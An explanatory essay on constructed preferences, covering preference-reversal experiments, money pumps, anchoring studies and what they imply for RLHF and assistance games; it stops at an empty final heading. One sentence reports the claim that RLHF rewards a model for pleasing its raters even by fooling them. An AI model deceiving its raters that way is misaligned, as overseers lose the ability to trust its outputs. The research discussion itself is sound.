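# Constructed preferences: whether some human values exist before they are elicited, and what an AI could learn about them

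## What an elicited value is supposed to report

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question about it, from whatever considerations they have in mind at that moment. The idea comes from behavioral decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose, and it competes with two older accounts of what happens when people say what they want. In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated all three accounts with a joke about baseball umpires, who rule each pitch a ball or a strike. The first umpire says he calls them as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that preferences are constructed.

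Tversky and Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of human values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, a value is like body temperature, which exists before anyone measures it and which people report as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, and on this view people simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. The third believes his call makes the pitch a strike, and on this view people have no value to report until somebody asks. Slovic takes the third view for a large class of decisions in *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review that opens with the joke. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but set a higher price on the other.

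The disagreement affects what a better questionnaire can achieve. If a patient has a preference before being asked, a better questionnaire could bring the answer closer to it, just as a camera over home plate could show that an umpire misjudged a pitch. If the question creates the preference, there is no earlier preference to check the answer against.

### Preferences, values and the conditions on them

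In a hypothetical case, a doctor can offer two drugs to a patient with advanced cancer. The stronger one gives eighteen months of life on average, most of them with nausea and exhaustion. The milder one gives twelve months with few side effects. This trade-off is common, and the doctor has to find out which drug the patient wants.

A *value* is something a person cares about, such as time with grandchildren or a clear head. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as one drug over another, or the price or rating that expresses that ranking. Someone who values health may prefer walking to taking the bus, but prefer the bus when it rains, without valuing health any less. *Elicitation* is any procedure that gets a person to state or show a preference, such as a waiter asking "coffee or tea?" or the doctor asking about the drugs.

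A person can have values without having a preference between particular options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference ranks options without including why one comes first, and they argue that people build their preferences from reasons and values. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on eliciting values through dialogue, draws on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff to make the similar point that in new situations, reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences. So the patient may be quite certain of caring about both time and a clear head, and still have no ranking of the two drugs.

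Economists usually require preferences to meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that for any two options, a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent, meaning they truly don't mind which they get. *Transitivity* means, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. With a few further conditions, an observer can represent all of the person's preferences by giving each option a number, called its utility, that is higher for options the person likes better.

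Completeness is the more doubtful of the two for hard choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe "preferential gaps", pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person isn't indifferent, so a small sum of money would hardly settle whether to emigrate, whereas a diner who is indifferent between two dishes would take whichever came with a free drink.

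Two more conditions concern how the question is asked. *Procedure invariance* requires equivalent ways of asking to give the same ranking. Slovic illustrates this with weight. Someone comparing two stones gets the same order by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each on a sliding scale. Similarly, the doctor can ask the patient to choose a drug, or ask how many extra months would make the stronger drug worth taking. A patient who picks the milder drug but answers "four months" has given conflicting rankings, because the stronger drug offers six.

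*Description invariance* requires a person to rank options the same way under equivalent descriptions. A shopper should like a yogurt equally well whether the label reads "95 percent fat-free" or "5 percent fat". Medical choices often fail this test. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites classic experiments in which people favored a treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although both rates described the same probabilities.

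Slovic notes that without both invariances, we can't represent a person's preferences as the maximization of utility, because the ranking would depend on who asked and how. But his claim that people construct their preferences is narrower than the umpire's joke. It covers choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It doesn't imply that people construct familiar preferences, such as a lifelong tea drinker's liking for tea, each time they choose.

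### Four things an uncertain answer can mean

Suppose the doctor asks, and after a long pause the patient says, "The milder one, I suppose." At least four different situations could produce that answer.

The patient may know what they want but not say it, perhaps because their daughter is in the room and hopes they will choose the stronger drug. This is a *hidden value*. The doctor doesn't know it, but would probably find out by talking to the patient alone.

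Or the patient has leaned towards the milder drug for weeks, but is tired and on some days mixes up the two names and gives the wrong one. This is a *stable preference reported with noise*. If the doctor could ask on ten different days, most of the answers would name the drug the patient prefers. Other errors are the same every time, as when a thermometer always reads half a degree high. Repeating the measurement doesn't help then, but someone who knows about the error can subtract it. In both cases there is a true value to recover.

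An *undiscovered preference* is harder to learn about by asking. If the patient has never had weeks of drug-induced nausea, their temperament may already determine how they would weigh it against extra months, but they can't report this because they don't know it yet. Two weeks on the stronger drug would show them a preference they already had.

Another patient has been through such a treatment before, understands the figures, and has nothing to hide, but nothing about them yet determines how many months of life a clear head is worth. They will come to want the stronger drug if the doctor begins with the survival figures, and the milder one if the doctor begins with what an ordinary day would be like. Both answers would be sincere, and neither would be a mistake, because the patient had no earlier preference to misreport. This is an *unformed value*, the only one of the four cases that fits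 the umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

One patient can be in several of these positions at once. Someone may have a firm, private wish not to die in a hospital but no settled view on the drugs. Even an unformed value rules out some trade-offs. The same patient would surely refuse to give up six months of life to avoid one mild headache, but has no answer yet for the less extreme trade-off they actually face.

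Physicians faced this difficulty early. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent, the rule that patients decide on their own treatment. In the usual model of shared decision-making, the physician supplies information and the patient supplies the preference. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the physician from the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean argued that this defense fails if the physician's information and framing help produce the preference, since the model treats the preference as the patient's own contribution. He advised physicians to help form preferences consciously, with more back-and-forth than usual and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules.

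### How AI developers try to capture what people want

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes so that the system can aim for high scores. Writing one by hand is risky. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the reward function from people.

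The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, typically by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better, and use these to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and it is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It matters most where answers can't be checked this way. If the cancer patient asks a chatbot about the two drugs, RLHF helps determine whether the reply is blunt or gentle.

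The step from comparisons to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics. Each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen. If one scores a point higher, its probability is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Lambert explains that this assumes each item has a latent strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. This is the body-temperature view of values expressed mathematically. If people split evenly between two answers, both get the same score, whether those people found the answers equally good, clicked carelessly or had no view.

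*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) states the assumptions that RLHF inherits from philosophy and economics more openly than most technical work does. The first is that human preferences and goals exist, and the second is that all of them can be quantified and measured. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also warn that a "value" in reinforcement learning is a numerical estimate of future reward, which has little to do with what a person cares about.

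The main theoretical alternative is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in their paper of that name. A human and a robot both receive the reward assigned by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot should learn to serve the human's desires without adopting them. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to fetch coffee for that person without wanting any itself.

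The unknown part of the reward function is a quantity called θ (theta). In one of the paper's examples, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that began by treating every θ as equally likely would infer from two staples that the human clearly prefers staples. It would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the human, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to teach the robot to make 50 of each. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both lead to a higher reward.

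In an assistance game, the robot's reward depends on what the human really wants, so the robot gains by resolving its uncertainty about that. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, see this as the great advantage over RLHF, which rewards a model for pleasing its raters, even by fooling them, and gives it little reason to ask what a user meant. The uncertainty is also supposed to give the robot a reason to let a person switch it off. For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the method up to building houses in an environment based on Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated builder working alone completed about 71 percent of the target house in 200 actions. With the assistant, it completed about 80 percent in 158. The assistant also saved real players a significant number of actions.

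The builder in that experiment could see the target house from the start, and the human in the formal definition of an assistance game has the same advantage. Before the first move, θ is drawn at random from a set of possibilities, the human observes it, and it stays fixed until the game is over. This is the multiplication-table view of values, and it works well for a hidden value, such as that of a patient who knows what they want but has not yet told anyone. The definition already fits less well when a patient's preference is undiscovered, since they would have to learn θ along with the machine.

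Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that matching an AI to one person's rewards assumes that the person's preferences are complete and don't change with time or context. Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that most work on making AI serve human wants treats preferences as fixed targets, even though eliciting a preference affects how it forms.

Let θ now stand for the weight that the cancer patient gives to length of life against freedom from side effects. An AI assistant built this way would start with a probability distribution over the possible weights and narrow it with each answer the patient gave. If the patient's value is unformed, none of those weights is the right one yet, which leaves open what the assistant is uncertain about.

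## Checking whether two ways of asking give the same answer

One way to find out whether a person already has a preference is to ask for it using two equivalent methods and check whether the answers conflict. This is a test of procedure invariance, and it doesn't require knowing what the person truly wants.

Psychologists developed the check with gambles, which have few parts and which an experimenter can pay out. Slovic recounts that in 1968 he and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people choosing between gambles looked mainly at the chances of winning and losing. When the same people set prices, they looked mainly at the amounts of money. This suggested that two gambles could be designed so that a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) reports three experiments in which many people showed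 such preference reversals.

### The Las Vegas bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a casino because college students playing for small sums might not try very hard. Their game, described in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), ran for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including a mathematician, a sheep rancher and seven casino dealers. They played with their own money. Most used chips worth 5 or 10 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75.

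One pair of bets looked like this:

- **Safe bet:** an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth the same on average. In twelve typical plays, the safe bet wins 12 chips eleven times and loses 24 once, for a gain of 132 − 24 = 108 chips, or 9 per play. The long shot wins 79 chips twice and loses 5 ten times, for a gain of 158 − 50 = 108 chips, also 9 per play.

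Players first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own, and the dealer told them they owned it and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then used the roulette wheel to produce a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Under this rule, players do best by naming what the bet is worth to them. If a bet is worth 9 chips to a player, naming 12 could make her miss an offer of 11, and naming 6 could force her to sell for 7.

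Slovic reports that players chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Of the players who chose the safe bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot.

The other pairs produced similar results. Across all ten pairs of favorable bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times and then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases, or 81 percent. They chose the long shot 255 times but priced the safe bet higher in only 25 of those cases, or 10 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that no reasonable rate of careless mistakes could produce such a lopsided pattern.

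They also considered whether players asked high prices simply because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep their bets. To test this, they included unfavorable bets, made by swapping the wins and losses of the favorable ones. A player could pay the dealer to take one of these bets away, and someone who loved to play would have paid as little as possible. Players still reversed their preferences. In 76 percent of the cases where they chose the bet with the large possible loss, they then offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet.

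### Draining a player of money

A person whose choices and prices conflict is open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the person but together leave them poorer. Lichtenstein and Slovic preserved a transcript in which Lichtenstein walks a student through one. The student had considered two bets. Bet A gave an 11/36 chance to win 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance to lose 150. Bet B gave a 35/36 chance to win 400 and a 1/36 chance to lose 100. He had chosen B all three times, but his latest prices were 550 points for A and 400 for B. The trades then went as follows:

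1. The student pays 550 points for bet A, which is what he said it was worth.
2. Lichtenstein offers to swap B for A. He accepts, since he prefers B.
3. She offers 401 points for B, one more than his price. He sells.

He now owns neither bet and has lost 149 points. As long as he stands by his answers, she can start again.

The student immediately saw and conceded that his answers were inconsistent. He could have made them consistent by lowering his price for A to 399, but he said this would only make him look rational, because A was worth more than that to him. He could also have switched his choice to A, but he said he would be happier playing B. Lichtenstein pressed him as hard as she could "short of actually insulting" him, and he still hadn't settled on a change.

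His explanation of the prices helps show where the conflict came from. He said he had about one chance in three of winning 1,600 points on A, and 550 is about a third of 1,600. This leaves out the likely loss of 150 points, which would bring the average value of A down to about 385 points, almost the same as B's 386. He named 400 for B because that was the most he could win.

The money pump matters because it turns an abstract conflict into a measurable loss. People can stop trading before they run out of money, and this student asked how many rounds there would be. But according to Slovic, some participants in the early experiments stuck to their answers and kept handing over money.

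### Economists try to make the effect disappear

Standard economic theory assumes that people rank their options and pick the highest, so preference reversals threatened its account of choice in general, not just of gambling. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) stated that they meant to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen reasons why the effect might be irrelevant. For example, the stakes might have been too low, or participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Participants might also have become richer during the experiment and changed their attitude to risk, or treated the request for a selling price as the start of a negotiation. Some might have been indifferent between two bets but had to pick one anyway.

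Grether and Plott designed their experiments to address these possibilities. They raised the incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, people still reversed their preferences. They concluded that the inconsistency went deeper than a lack of transitivity, and that perhaps people weren't maximizing anything even in very simple choices.

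Slovic's review describes stronger measures that other economists took to try to eliminate the reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the payoffs and made one bet in each pair worth more on average, so that mistakes would cost something. Reilly (1982) put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses. He got somewhat fewer reversals but still a substantial number. In the 1990s two groups eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the reversals persisted among people who answered once or twice without such training, which is how most surveys work.

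### What a reversal implies

A reversal can mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that choosing and pricing don't measure the same thing. A short derivation shows that these are the only possible explanations.

Write S for the safe bet and L for the long shot, and c(S) and c(L) for the prices a person sets on them. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and ~ means that the person is indifferent. A reversal consists of two observations:

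S ≻ L, and c(L) > c(S)

If procedure invariance holds, the price of a bet is the sum that the person likes exactly as much as the bet. So c(S) ~ S and c(L) ~ L. Since people prefer more money to less, we can link everything into one chain:

c(S) ~ S ≻ L ~ c(L) ≻ c(S)

Judging by his prices, Lichtenstein's student likes bet B as much as 400 points and bet A as much as 550 points. He prefers B to A, so if his preferences were transitive, he would prefer 400 points to 550. But he prefers 550 points to 400. So either his preferences aren't transitive, or at least one of his prices isn't the sum he likes as much as the bet.

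Some economists, such as Loomes and Sugden, responded to the reversals by building theories of choice without transitivity. These theories can still assume that choices and prices reveal the same preferences. If invariance fails, economists have to give up that assumption.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell the explanations apart. They added a sum of money, X, and had people choose between it and each bet. They then looked at the reversals in which X lay between the two prices. For the student, X might be 475 points. He has said that A is worth more than that and B less, so his choices ought to follow suit. The diagnosis depends on what he actually picks:

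| Long shot or X? | Safe bet or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Circular preferences: S over L, L over X, X over S |
| X | X | Price of the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Price of the safe bet too low |
| X | Safe bet | Both prices off |

"Too high" here means higher than the person's own choices imply. It doesn't mean that the choices are right and the prices wrong.

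The experiment covered 18 sets of bets and sums, and people reversed at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. Only about 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences, and the other 90 percent were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing the long shot caused nearly two thirds of all reversals. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions by a somewhat different method. So most people who reverse have orderly preferences as long as they only make choices, and the conflict appears when they also have to name a price.

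### Why prices and choices pull apart

The main explanation is *compatibility*, meaning that a feature of an option counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. When people set a price in dollars, the prize dominates their answer because it is also in dollars. The probability of winning is harder to convert into dollars, and people who start from the prize and adjust downwards usually don't adjust enough, as happened with the student who took a third of 1,600 points.

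If this is right, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) tested this with 248 students in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. Some pairs of bets offered money. Others offered prizes such as cinema passes, with an 89 percent chance of a one-week pass to all the cinemas in town against a 33 percent chance of a one-month pass. The students chose the safer bet about equally often, 63 percent of the time for money and 66 percent for the other prizes. But they priced the safer bet higher in only 33 percent of the money pairs, compared with 54 percent of the non-money pairs. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Some may have remained because people can still work out roughly what a cinema pass costs.

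The effect also occurs without risk. In another experiment, students considered delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time but put a higher cash value on it only 25 percent of the time. To test whether this happened because people priced the payments one at a time but chose between them side by side, Slovic and colleagues had a new group rate the attractiveness of each payment separately on a scale from 0 to 20. Ratings conflicted with choices in only 11 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for prices, so most of the conflict came from using a dollar scale.

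Compatibility explains why people give extra weight to large prizes when they set prices. A second effect, *prominence*, makes people more likely to choose the option that is better on whatever they consider most important. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988), people compared two highway safety programs. One cost $55 million and saved more lives, but at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67 percent picked this costlier program. Other groups did a *matching* task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the two programs equally good. Someone who fills in $40 million for the costlier program must prefer the other one when the costlier program is priced at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4 percent of the people who did the matching task favored the costlier program.

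Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that matching forces people to work out how much money a life-saving measure is worth, while a choice lets them avoid the calculation. "It saves more lives" is a good reason to pick a program and is easy to defend to others.

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found both effects when they gave 200 students twelve pairs of bets. One pair offered a 33/36 chance of $50 or an 18/36 chance of $125. Each student made choices, set prices and did one of two kinds of matching. If procedure invariance held, the four methods would favor the safer bet equally often.

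| Method | Question for the student | Share favoring the safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which bet would you rather play? | 76% |
| Matching a probability | What chance of $125 is as good as a 33/36 chance of $50? | 73% |
| Matching a prize | What prize at 18/36 is as good as a 33/36 chance of $50? | 49% |
| Pricing | What is each bet worth in cash? | 37% |

People who answered in probabilities favored the safe bet, which had the better chance of winning, and people who answered in dollars leaned towards the bet with the bigger prize, as compatibility predicts. Choosing uses neither unit, so if compatibility were the only influence, the share of people choosing the safe bet should have fallen between the shares favoring it in the two kinds of matching. It was higher than both. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people also treat the chance of winning as the more important feature,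 and that this pushes their choices further towards the safe bet.

The same two effects would give the cancer doctor reason to be careful. If the doctor asks how many extra months would justify the stronger drug, the patient has to answer in months, so length of life will probably weigh more than it otherwise would. If the doctor instead asks the patient to choose between the two drugs, a patient who cares most about a clear head will probably choose the milder one. The doctor can get either answer without meaning to influence the patient.

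### Newer evidence on treatments and everyday goods

Health experts show the prominence effect too. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, tested 1,217 members of the Swedish public and more than 120 specialists in setting health-care priorities. One cancer treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1 percent of patients. Another killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally good. Later they chose between the two treatments at the cost they had named. If they had no preference, about half might be expected to pick each one. Across this and a second scenario, the public chose the safer treatment 92 percent of the time and the experts 84 percent.

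This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an indifferent person can pick either treatment without contradiction and may always break ties in favor of safety. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much more people would have paid before switching. They also excluded participants who refused to put a higher cost on the safer treatment, which left 660 of the 1,217 in the cancer scenario. The highway experiment doesn't depend on ties, and its gap between 67 and 4 percent is too large to dismiss.

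*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, a paper with 22 studies, shows that prices can be steadier than choices, although most work in this tradition treats prices as the more distorted answer. In one of its experiments, 400 Americans considered two macarons delivered sooner or three delivered a week later. When the smaller box would come immediately, only 43 percent chose to wait for three. When both deliveries were about a year away, 88 percent chose three. The delay had much less effect on prices. Other participants said how much they would pay for each box, and among those who named different amounts, 76 percent would pay more for three macarons when the smaller box would come immediately, compared with 88 percent when both deliveries were about a year away.

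The paper's explanation is that being asked for a price makes people think of what similar things cost in shops. Three macarons cost more than two whenever they arrive, so thinking of shop prices keeps people's answers consistent when the delivery date changes. This works only for features that affect market prices, such as size or quantity. It also makes the consistency weaker evidence of what people want. Someone who is hungry now and wants two macarons today may still put a higher price on three because three normally cost more, and their answer would then reflect the bakery's prices rather than what they want for lunch.

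Asking for a price can also make people think in market terms about things they would rather keep out of the market. In a 1993 experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between better air quality and a computer upgrade, and also said what each was worth to them in cash. Forty-one percent chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. Computers have familiar prices, while people can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air. A government would conclude that these people wanted computers if it asked them for prices, but clean air if it held a vote.

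Finding two methods that agree may not solve the elicitor's problem. In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) offered people a sum of cash and asked what chance of winning a larger prize would persuade them to give it up. These probability answers conflicted with choices less often than prices did, and a model in which people choose with some randomness could account for the remaining conflicts. But a person's apparent taste for risk under one method didn't correlate with their apparent taste for risk under another. In some comparisons, people who made more errors within a method had fewer conflicts between methods. Two methods can agree because they share a bias, just as two bathroom scales that both read three kilos too high will give the same wrong weight, so a conflict between methods is more informative than an agreement.

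### What a failed check proves

A conflict between two procedures is informative only if they really are equivalent, and it is easy to assume wrongly that they are. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) had 240 people choose between gambles and sure amounts, and changed only which sure amounts were on offer. One gamble was a 1 percent chance of £400, worth £4 on average. The standard list of sure amounts runs from £1 to £400, with most of them above £4. A second list was evenly spaced from £0.40 to £7.60, with as many amounts below £4 as above. When the chance of winning was small, people generally appeared to seek risk with the standard list and avoid it with the even one. Kusev and colleagues concluded that people construct their attitude to risk during the questioning.

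That may be so, but someone with a fixed preference could produce the same switch. Suppose a person always values this gamble at £3.50, slightly below its expected value of £4, which makes them slightly cautious. On the standard list they turn down £2.70 and accept £7.30. The usual scoring method takes the midpoint, £5, and counts them as a risk seeker because £5 is more than £4. On the even list they turn down £2.80 and accept £4, so the midpoint is £3.40 and they count as cautious. Their preference didn't change, but the gaps in the standard list were too wide to measure it accurately. Before deciding that a person has contradicted themselves, an elicitor should check whether one fixed preference could have produced both answers.

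Where the procedures are equivalent, as with the Las Vegas bets, a reversal proves that the two answers don't both reflect a single ranking. But there may still be a fact that both methods distort. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky also had students predict the 1987 market value of twelve large companies. Half the students answered in dollars and half ranked each company from 1 to 100. The two groups put the companies in different orders, because those who answered in dollars gave more weight to the previous year's value in dollars, and those who answered in ranks gave more weight to the companies' profit rank. Yet each company had a market value that didn't depend on the students' answers.

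Lichtenstein and Slovic first saw their results this way. In the Las Vegas report, they wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information can lead people to use shortcuts that do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". On this reading, people already have the values, but the prices they give don't reflect them accurately. By 1995, Slovic had come to think that people often construct the preference itself. The reversals are consistent with both views, so we can't use them to tell which is right.

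Someone who gives conflicting answers may still have some settled preferences. The prices the student in the transcript gave contradicted his choices, but he chose B every time, expected to be happier playing it, and held to that under pressure. He may well have had a settled liking for near-certain wins but no settled idea of what a gamble was worth in points. Similarly, a cancer patient who gives the doctor conflicting answers about the two drugs may still care deeply about having a clear head, and may have done so for years.

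## Telling an unformed preference from a noisy or undiscovered one

A preference reversal shows that a person's two answers can't both reflect one ranking, but it leaves open whether the person had a ranking at all. Randomly assigning people different starting points and observing where their answers settle can help researchers investigate this. Someone who already has a value should settle on the same answer from any starting point.

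### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the doctor asks the cancer patient how many extra months of life would make the stronger drug worth taking, repeats the question over several weeks, and gets varying answers. The patient may have a stable preference and report it with noise, may have a preference they haven't discovered yet, or may not have formed one.

If the answers are noisy, each one is the true value plus a random error. Say the true value is eight months and a typical answer is off by three months. Answers are as likely to be too high as too low, so their errors tend to cancel out when the answers are averaged. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the average of nine answers would typically be off by one month.

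Economists apply the same idea to choices in *random-utility models*. In these models, a person's liking for option A at a given moment is v_A + e_A, where v_A stays the same and e_A is a new random error each time. The person picks A over B whenever

v_A + e_A > v_B + e_B

With one common assumption about how the errors vary, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula from RLHF.

With two options, a random-utility model can fit any split of the choices, because every split corresponds to some gap between v_A and v_B. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person had fixed values. The models become testable with the added assumption that errors don't depend on irrelevant details of the questioning. Suppose one large group of patients happens to hear the number three before answering and another hears the number twelve. If the second group's average answer is clearly higher, random error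 can't explain the difference.

If patients have a preference they haven't yet discovered, the two groups can differ in this way at first. Patients who have never taken the drug have to guess how they would feel about it, and an irrelevant number may sway their guesses. But weeks of taking the drug should correct those guesses, so the two groups should end up with the same average.

Experience can't correct an unformed preference in this way, because there is no true value for the answers to approach. The first number may permanently determine the answer. Later answers can still look orderly, since people remember what they said before and try to be consistent.

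| The patients' value | Gap between the groups at first | Gap after experience |
|---|---|---|
| Stable but noisy | None | None |
| Undiscovered | Possible | Closes |
| Unformed | Likely | Remains |

A lasting gap between the two groups isn't quite conclusive, because it would also appear if the first number permanently biased how patients reported a fixed value.

### Prices that follow a social security number

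The best-known experiments of this kind are in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In the first, 55 business students looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, which are essentially random, and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. One answer was chosen at random to count, and students knew they might have to buy something.

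The digits worked as an *anchor*, a number that pulls a later valuation towards it. Students with high digits offered much more than students with low ones:

| Product | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
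| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so these averages are rough, but the effect was statistically significant for every product. Students with the highest numbers offered more than twice as much for the average wine as those with the lowest numbers offered for the rare one.

Yet over 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*, because the overall level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

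Their explanation is that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Her number ends in 25. Her range doesn't settle whether she would buy the average wine for $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. That answer becomes a precedent for pricing the rare wine, which she now thinks must be worth more than $25 because it is better than a wine she has just agreed to buy at that price. If she had said no, she would still have priced the rare wine above the average one, but both prices would have been lower.

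So consistent answers are weak evidence that a preference existed before anyone asked about it. An economist who saw only this student's prices would conclude that she already knew what she wanted.

### An unpleasant noise

The students might have taken the anchor as a hint about what the products cost in shops, so Ariely and colleagues next tested something without a market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. Participants heard a 30-second sample first, so they knew what they were pricing.

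In this experiment, 132 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), listened to the sample. One group considered whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, another if paid 50 cents, and a third didn't consider any price. In each of nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. As in the Las Vegas game, a random offer, this time from a computer, then determined whether they heard the noise and how much they were paid.

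Participants who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 43.9 cents for those with no anchor. As a result, the 50-cent group listened to 2.8 noises on average and earned $1.53, while the 10-cent group listened to 4.5 and earned $2.16.

All groups raised their prices by similar proportions when the noise lasted longer. Prices fell somewhat as the rounds went on, but the groups showed no sign of converging. We would expect this lack of convergence if participants' values were unformed. If they had been discovering how much they disliked the noise, nine rounds of pricing and repeated listening should have brought the groups closer together.

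Another experiment shows how an orderly set of prices can grow from an arbitrary start. Ninety students priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, with the first three digits of their social security number as the anchor. Those with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76. Some students priced the shortest noise first and others the longest:

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
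|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The opening prices were $3.78 for the 100-second noise and $5.16 for the 600-second noise, a fairly small difference given the gap in length. Students then raised their prices for longer noises and lowered them for shorter ones. Both adjustments were sensible, but the two groups ended up almost $2 apart on the same 300-second noise.

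Ariely and colleagues also tested whether trading with others would remove the effect. Fifty-three students bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to earn money by listening to a noise. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and each received the fourth-lowest bid. Groups that had started with an anchor of 10 cents received 8 cents per noise on average, and groups that had started with $1 received 59 cents. Bids within a group moved closer together over time, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed apart. Students could learn from one another's bids, but everyone in their group had seen the same anchor.

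If people treat anchors as information, a later anchor should count as much as an earlier one. Forty-four students heard three different noises, each with its own anchor. Half saw anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the rest saw them in reverse order. For the third noise, students with the 90-cent anchor asked for 45.3 cents on average, while those with the 10-cent anchor asked for 63.1. The first anchor affected their answers more than the latest one, even though it was for a different noise.

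### What the anchor left unchanged

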